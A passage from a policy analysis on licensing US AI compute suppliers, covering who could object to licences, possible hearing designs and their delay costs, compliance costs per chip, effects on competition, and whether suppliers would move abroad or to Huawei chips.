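Outsiders have no comparable role in export licensing. The Export Control Reform Act requires the Commerce Department to keep licence applications secret unless it decides that releasing them would be in the national interest. If Nvidia applied to ship 5,000 chips to a data centre in Johor, AMD and the research nonprofit C4ADS would normally not know about the application, so they could not object. Secrecy protects the seller from rivals that might try to win the customer, and it avoids alerting a buyer that officials are investigating.

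Other agencies have much more influence. A 1995 executive order lets the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review an application and recommend refusal. If the agencies disagree, they can take the dispute to more senior officials and eventually to the President. The order generally allows 90 days to settle an application or refer it to the President. Classified evidence can therefore affect the decision without being published.

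The public can usually comment on the general rules instead, although the November 2026 remote-access rule took effect before BIS had considered any comments. People commenting on a rule can argue that Chinese companies should not be able to rent American chips at all, while people objecting to a particular applicant can argue only that it fails to meet the rule. If a compute law followed the NRC's practice, someone who believed that nobody should train larger models would have to argue this when the agency wrote its rules, and could not repeat the argument against every new data centre.

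A domestic compute licence could be less secret than an export licence because it would cover a company's whole business rather than a single sale. But the agency would need to keep confidential any parts of the application that describe individual customers.

### Who would use the right to object?

Recent disputes over data centres suggest that neighbours would be among the most active objectors. In August 2025, Tucson's city council unanimously refused to annex the land for Project Blue, a large data-centre development, after residents complained about the water and electricity it would use. The developer then pursued the project outside the city, with a cooling system that needed less water. The same month, a Virginia judge voided the rezoning of land for the Prince William Digital Gateway, a plan for dozens of data centres near a Civil War battlefield, because the county had not given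 proper public notice.

In both cases, local people had considerable power without any compute licence. Neither dispute was about who would rent the chips or what the customers would train. If Tucson residents had raised the same objections to a compute licence, the agency would have had to tell them that it had no authority over water. They might still have filed an objection, because a second chance to stop a project is useful even when the legal argument is weak.

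Living near a data centre is also a poor test of who has a stake in its licence. A reactor accident mainly threatens the people around it, so it makes sense for the NRC to presume that nearby residents have standing. But if a model trained in a Virginia data centre breaks into hospital networks, the affected patients could be in Leeds or São Paulo. They would also struggle to meet the usual court test for standing, because nobody can show a concrete injury from a model that doesn't exist yet. The simplest solution is to let anyone comment and reserve stronger rights for people with specific evidence.

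### What outsiders could contribute

Outsiders could help most by giving the agency facts it doesn't have. Suppose a cloud company turns away a customer that refuses to name its owners, and later learns that the customer has rented 3,000 chips from Ridgeline. An inspector who examined only Ridgeline's written procedures would find nothing wrong.

The cloud company could provide this information in a confidential tip, without any hearing. But agencies sometimes ignore or lose tips, as several DEA offices apparently did with companies' reports of suspicious orders. A formal comment is harder to lose if the agency must answer it in writing before issuing the licence.

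Objection rights could also make it harder for an agency to favour the companies it regulates. Officials reluctant to refuse a large cloud company a licence have a reason to be careful if objectors can go to court when the agency ignores their evidence, as objectors did in the WLBT case. However, regulated companies can use the same rights against one another, and they have more money for lawyers than residents' groups do.

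People may also be more willing to accept a decision if they had a chance to contest it. The NRC's chairman, Ho K. Nieh, emphasized that its faster hearings preserve public participation, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Greater acceptance is a good reason to publish applications and answer comments, but a weaker reason to let anyone force a hearing, since people who spend two years on a hearing that could never have changed the result may trust the agency less.

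### What objections could cost

A compute supplier would lose far more from a delay than a rival would spend to cause one. If Ridgeline's 20,000 chips sat idle for a year awaiting a hearing, the company would lose about $350 million in rent at $2 per chip per hour. The NRC roughly estimates that an objector's work takes 1,950 hours. Even at $500 an hour, that would cost the rival less than $1 million.

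Experience with drug registration suggests that this danger is real. In 1995 the DEA abolished competitors' power to force hearings on bulk manufacturers because it feared such abuse. Excluding competitors would go too far, since they may have the best evidence. The agency could instead require them to swear to their facts and fine them for false statements. Most importantly, it should keep reviewing the application while it considers an objection, so that filing one doesn't in itself delay the decision.

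Objectors could also learn secrets. A security audit that lists a data centre's weaknesses would help a thief as much as an honest critic, and a customer list would help a rival. The location is less sensitive because a large data centre is hard to hide. The agency could publish the owners, the general location and the approximate number of chips, and withhold the audit and the customers' names.

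Keeping an applicant's audit secret would leave objectors unable to test the evidence that matters most. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a procedure that gives parties access to some sensitive unclassified information when they can justify their request. A compute agency could let a lawyer with a security clearance read the audit and question the applicant on the objectors' behalf, without showing the objectors the document.

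### Three workable designs

Congress could choose among three designs that would avoid hearings as long as the NRC's. The delays below are estimates for Ridgeline's Ohio site, which the agency licensed after 55 days.

| Design | What outsiders can do | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Open comment | Anyone can comment for 30 days, and the agency must answer substantial points | Usually none, or about two months after a serious objection |
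| Screened petition | Anyone with sworn, specific evidence can ask an independent judge for a hearing | About 5 days if the judge rejects the petition, about 95 if the judge accepts it |
| Complaint after licensing | Anyone can ask the agency to review a licence already in force | None before opening |

Open comment would be the easiest to run. The agency would publish Ridgeline's application on day 1 and close comments on day 30. Ridgeline would then have ten days to reply, and the agency would have 15 days left to decide on time. The estimate that a serious objection would take two months comes from the 62-day difference between bank mergers in 2025. It could be too high, because the comments did not cause all of that difference. Commenters could not question witnesses, and an agency determined to approve Ridgeline's application could reply to them and approve it anyway.

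Under the screened petition, objectors would also have 30 days to file. A judge from outside the licensing office would then have 30 days to decide whether the petition raised a factual dispute that could change the decision. If it did, the judge would hold a hearing, mostly in writing, and rule within 90 days, so the process would end by day 150. Ridgeline has 12,000 chips in Ohio, and the extra 95 days could cost it about $55 million in rent, or much less if it had applied while the building was still under construction. The agency could reduce the cost further by letting Ridgeline serve ordinary customers while it waited.

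The 90-day limit is ambitious. The NRC allows much longer in most contested cases, though licensing a reactor involves harder technical questions than deciding whether a cloud company checks its customers. If judges routinely missed the deadline, rivals could cause delays, as drug manufacturers once could.

If complaints came after licensing, Ridgeline could open on day 55, when the public would see its licence. If a rival later found that Ridgeline was serving a smuggler's front company, it could file a complaint, and the agency would have 60 days to answer. This process suits problems that appear only once a supplier has customers, such as the unchecked order from the advertising company. A complaint would come too late if someone had already stolen a frontier model from a badly guarded site.

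The designs can also be combined. Open comment and later complaints are cheap enough to use for every licensed supplier. Congress could limit screened petitions to sites that will hold the weights of frontier models, where a mistake is hardest to reverse. BIS and the intelligence agencies should be able to object in every case and submit classified evidence to the judge, because a competitor or a neighbour is unlikely to know that a foreign government has placed someone on the applicant's staff.

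## Would licensing entrench the largest suppliers or send compute abroad?

Large suppliers could benefit from a licensing law even if they had no right to object to a newcomer's application. A new supplier would have to pay for a licence before it earned any rent, while the largest suppliers could spread the same cost over a million chips or more. If licensing were expensive or slow enough, suppliers might also build their data centres abroad.

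### A concentrated market without a licence

According to Epoch AI, the five hyperscalers had raised their share of the world's AI compute to 71 percent by the end of 2025. The United States did not license domestic suppliers, so licensing did not cause the increase. The high cost of building data centres is a more likely reason.

Chip design is at least as concentrated. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (November 2026) still described Nvidia as the world's dominant producer of AI chips.

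The other 29 percent of compute belongs to a mix of owners, including specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave. These "neoclouds" mainly rent out AI chips. They found a market among customers that need more chips than the hyperscalers can provide, including Microsoft, itself a hyperscaler. But this leaves them dependent on much larger companies, and Nvidia can decide which neoclouds get chips.

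### How a licence can protect existing suppliers

Delay would probably hurt a new supplier more than paperwork would. Suppose a new company has 10,000 H100s ready and waits 30 days for its licence. At $2 an hour for each chip, it loses $14.4 million, or $1,440 per chip. A company with a million chips that waits 30 days to add another 10,000 loses the same amount, but this is only about $14 for each chip it owns. If licensed companies only have to notify the agency when they expand, as Ridgeline did, the large company loses nothing.

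Licensing is also harder on companies that rely on loans. Under the 2025 Diffusion Rule, local data-centre operators in countries such as Malaysia could have applied for approval, but they usually borrow heavily and need customers quickly to repay their loans. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, CSIS expected many of them to lease their buildings to American or allied cloud companies that already had approval. Those cloud companies would have had to meet 19 requirements, but most of the work was already routine for them. Some of the allied companies were neoclouds, so the rule would have favoured approved companies over unapproved ones as much as large companies over small ones.

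The November 2026 rule's exemption for American-owned companies also gives them an advantage in countries such as Malaysia, where local cloud companies need a licence for every shipment of advanced chips, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

Large suppliers could also influence the standards. Smith notes that expertise in machine learning is concentrated in industry and universities and lacking in the federal government. An agency would therefore have to ask suppliers what a secure data centre looks like, and a hyperscaler could recommend the expensive procedures it already uses. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) notes that Microsoft has called for the government to license large models and the data centres that host them. Microsoft may believe licensing would make AI safer, but it could also meet the requirements more easily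 than a new competitor could.

Smaller companies can share the work of responding to proposals. The i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) on the Commerce Department's know-your-customer (KYC) proposal are about 40 pages long. Most of the coalition's members are small or medium-sized businesses, few of which could easily have written so much on their own.

### The critique of AI licensing

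Guha and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, wrote about licences for AI models and their developers rather than for compute suppliers. They argue that such rules can fail in two ways. A rule is "vertically misaligned" if it does little to reduce the harm it is meant to prevent, and "horizontally misaligned" if it achieves one aim at the expense of another, for example by improving safety but reducing competition.

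They see several reasons why a licence might do little to reduce harm. Officials would struggle to write a safety standard for a model that people can use for almost anything. Developers update their models often, so the agency would have to decide which updates need a new licence. Small models keep catching up with larger ones, so a threshold based on compute would miss some dangerous models. Developers could also work abroad to avoid the law.

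Their other main concern is harm to competition. Large companies could afford the licensing process more easily than small ones, which might leave economic power in fewer hands. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a shorter statement of the argument, adds that licensing could make the public less safe by hindering useful safety research.

The practical objections are weaker for suppliers, because data centres are easier to inspect than models and new buildings are easier to notice than software updates. The competition objection applies to them almost unchanged, because they would also have fixed costs.

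Smith supports considering licences, but he too warns that overly complex or broad rules could "lock in the dominance of a handful of powerful companies". He is equally worried that weak rules or an incompetent agency would leave security threats unaddressed, so he treats the danger to competition as a reason to design the law carefully, not to abandon it.

### Evidence from other licensed industries

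Guha and colleagues cite the pharmaceutical industry as an example of high barriers to entry. A study of 63 of the 355 new medicines that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2009 and 2018 estimated the median cost of bringing one to market at $1.141 billion. That figure is a poor guide to the cost of a supplier's licence because it covers research and development, much of which a company would have to do anyway to find out whether its drug was any good.

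Medical devices are a slightly closer comparison. Another study found that new high-risk devices approved by the FDA between 2001 and 2018 faced meaningful competition only from established companies. This fits the claim that approval keeps newcomers out but doesn't prove it, since complex devices might be hard for a new company to develop even without an approval process.

A 2015 White House report found that occupational licensing reduced employment in the occupations it covered. But studies of previously unregulated health-care work found that service quality improved after licensing began. Other research suggests that each further tightening of the requirements improves quality by less, so a compute agency should be more sceptical of later security requirements than of the first ones.

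The number of refusals is a bad measure of how much a licence restricts entry. The Federal Reserve refuses almost no bank applications, but that count leaves out companies that withdrew or never applied. In drug licensing, a company with less money than Chattem might have given up during the five-year wait for an importer's registration, and it would not have been counted as a refusal.

### Compliance cost per chip

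BIS officially estimates that one export-licence application takes 29.4 minutes (Federal Register, 2025). That would cost about $77 at $158 an hour, the labour rate that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses for its own staff. The estimate is very low, and seems to cover filling in the form but not investigating the customer, which is most of the work.

The NRC's rough estimate for an applicant in a contested reactor case is 3,925 hours, or about $620,000 at the same rate. This is probably too high for an ordinary supplier's licence, but it suggests what a dispute could cost. The table uses invented figures for the yearly cost of audits and customer checks, with $1 million for the small supplier and $20 million for the large one, which has more sites and customers.

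| Cost | Per chip, 10,000 chips | Per chip, 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| One export-licence form | 0.8 cents | Less than 0.01 cents |
| One contested application | $62 | 62 cents |
| One year of audits and customer checks | $100 | $20 |

In this example, the small supplier pays five times as much per chip for audits and checks. But a chip rented out all year at $2 an hour brings in $17,520, so the extra $80 is less than half a percent of the rent. The difference might matter in a price war, but it wouldn't normally decide whether the company survived.

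If a company with only 500 chips also had to spend $1 million a year on audits and checks, it would pay $2,000 per chip, or about 11 percent of the rent. For the supplier with 10,000 chips, a 30-day wait for a licence would cost more than 14 years of audits and checks. Congress could therefore protect competition best by exempting the smallest suppliers and deciding quickly on everyone else.

### Sparing small suppliers

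A threshold of about 10,000 H100s would exempt the company with 500 chips. The definition of a supplier also has to be narrow. Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order* warned that the 2024 KYC proposal would probably apply to smaller companies, because it seemed to cover services such as domain-name resolution, which helps computers find websites and can't be used to train an AI model.

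Guha and colleagues point out a weakness in laws that exempt small companies. A 2023 Senate bill would have licensed only "dominant" platforms, judged by their users and sales, so it might have missed OpenAI, which was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT. A threshold based on chips would largely avoid this problem, because an obscure supplier with 50,000 H100s would still need a licence.

Thresholds can also discourage growth. If a supplier with 9,900 chips added 200 and had to start spending $1 million a year on compliance, each extra chip would add $5,000 a year in compliance costs. The law could phase in the duties instead. The Diffusion Rule's small-order exception did something similar for exports. Under Bureau of Industry and Security guidance, sellers had to notify the agency about shipments of 3.2 million TPP, or roughly 200 H100s. According to CSIS, the exception's yearly limit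 of about 1,700 H100s would have allowed only about 450 of Nvidia's newer GB300s. The government would therefore have had to raise the limit regularly to keep exempting small buyers.

Fees could be proportional to the number of chips a licensee has. If an agency needed $100 million a year and its licensees had eight million H100-equivalents between them, it could charge $12.50 per H100-equivalent. Ridgeline would pay $250,000, and a company with a million H100-equivalents would pay $12.5 million. The DEA instead charges every bulk manufacturer the same fee, though it is too low to keep many companies out.

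Time limits on licensing decisions would help new suppliers more than lower fees would. Such limits can speed up reviews, but an agency may meet them by checking less. Guha and colleagues report that the FDA's median review time was 2.8 years from 1986 to 1992, and 10.1 months for standard drug applications in 2018. Researchers found that some of the time saved may have come from relying on weaker evidence. Lighter checking is less worrying for a data centre, because an inspector can return after it opens.

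The law also has to specify what happens when the agency misses its deadline for deciding on a licence. The November 2026 rule doesn't explain what happens to data centres that apply for a licence but don't receive one within 90 days, which Legal 500 lists as an open question. A compute law could give applicants still waiting after the deadline a provisional licence to serve ordinary customers, but not to hold the weights of frontier models. New suppliers would then get some of the protection that existing ones get when they renew.

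Congress should copy drug law's duty to maintain adequate competition, but not the accompanying instruction to limit the number of firms. It should also make the duty more specific, because the courts have left the DEA free to give it little weight. For example, Congress could require the licensing agency to estimate what each new standard would cost a supplier with 10,000 chips, and to publish how long new and existing suppliers wait for decisions.

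### Would suppliers move abroad?

Chip companies often argue that American restrictions will help their foreign competitors. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024) said that overseas markets make up more than 80 percent of American chip sales and that the industry needs this revenue for research. That figure covers all chips, not just AI chips. The argument is also about export controls, and licensing domestic suppliers would not stop Nvidia from selling to a customer in France. NPR reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang personally lobbied President Trump to loosen the limits on sales to China.

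Oracle had a more specific reason to oppose the Diffusion Rule. It planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS thought would probably put it over the rule's limit of 7 percent of a company's AI compute in any one such country. An Oracle executive published three increasingly forceful blog posts about the rule in under seven weeks. Oracle's complaint shows that suppliers want to build abroad, but not that domestic rules drive them there, because American law put hardly any duties on domestic suppliers at the time.

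Cheap electricity and quick construction are more obvious reasons to move abroad. CSIS reported that Malaysia had about 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2023 and was on course for 3.5 gigawatts by 2027. CSIS criticized the Diffusion Rule, but it observed that cloud companies follow "economic logic, not national security priorities" and tend to go to places with cheap power and financial incentives.

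The cost of a licence would be small compared with differences in power prices. A data centre with 20,000 H100s uses at least 25 megawatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip, so each chip needs about 11,000 kilowatt-hours a year. A price difference of one cent per kilowatt-hour is worth about $110 per chip a year. If Ridgeline spent $1 million a year on compliance, that would be $50 per chip, about what it would save if its electricity were half a cent cheaper. Ridgeline would be unlikely to move to Brazil just to avoid that cost, but a year's wait for a licence would be a much stronger reason to move.

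If Ridgeline did move, the exemption for American companies would let it take its chips to Malaysia without an export licence, and it could still rent them to customers in California. Congress could close this gap by applying the compute licence to American suppliers wherever their chips are. It could also cover foreign suppliers that rent large amounts of compute to American developers, although inspecting them would require help from their governments.

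Export rules can affect where companies build, but the evidence from 2025 consists mostly of forecasts. CSIS expected Australia, with about 3 gigawatts of planned capacity, to gain some of the business that Malaysia would lose. Nobody could test this forecast because the Trump administration never enforced the rule, which CSIS had expected it to keep and expand. It is too early to measure the effects of the November 2026 rule. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on it, according to National Law Review.

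### Could Chinese chips fill the gap?

A supplier that wanted to avoid American rules altogether would need chips that American companies don't make. The main alternative is Huawei's Ascend series. CSIS cites a projection that China would produce 1.8 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips by the end of 2025, compared with 14.3 million AI chips deployed by American laboratories and hyperscalers in the United States alone.

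The difference in computing power was larger because each Huawei chip was slower. The 910B performs 280 to 400 trillion operations a second, against 989 trillion for an H100 and 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's best Blackwell chip. If all 1.8 million had been 910Bs, they would have equalled about 510,000 to 730,000 H100s, or 3 to 5 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. The true figure was probably higher, since the 910C is more powerful, but Huawei would still have had few chips to spare for foreign customers.

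Software is another obstacle, because many developers rely on CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools, and would have to rebuild parts of their systems to use Huawei's Ascend chips. Of 263 AI models whose hardware was known, only two used Ascend chips, according to Epoch AI data cited by CSIS.

These figures come from early 2025, and CSIS cautioned that Chinese companies might catch up over time and that countries shut out by American rules might cooperate on chips of their own. Both risks depend much more on whether foreign buyers can get American chips than on whether American suppliers need a licence at home. If BIS refused to let a cloud company in Jakarta buy Nvidia's chips, the company would have a reason to try Huawei's, but requiring Ridgeline to fix its passwords in Texas would not give it one.
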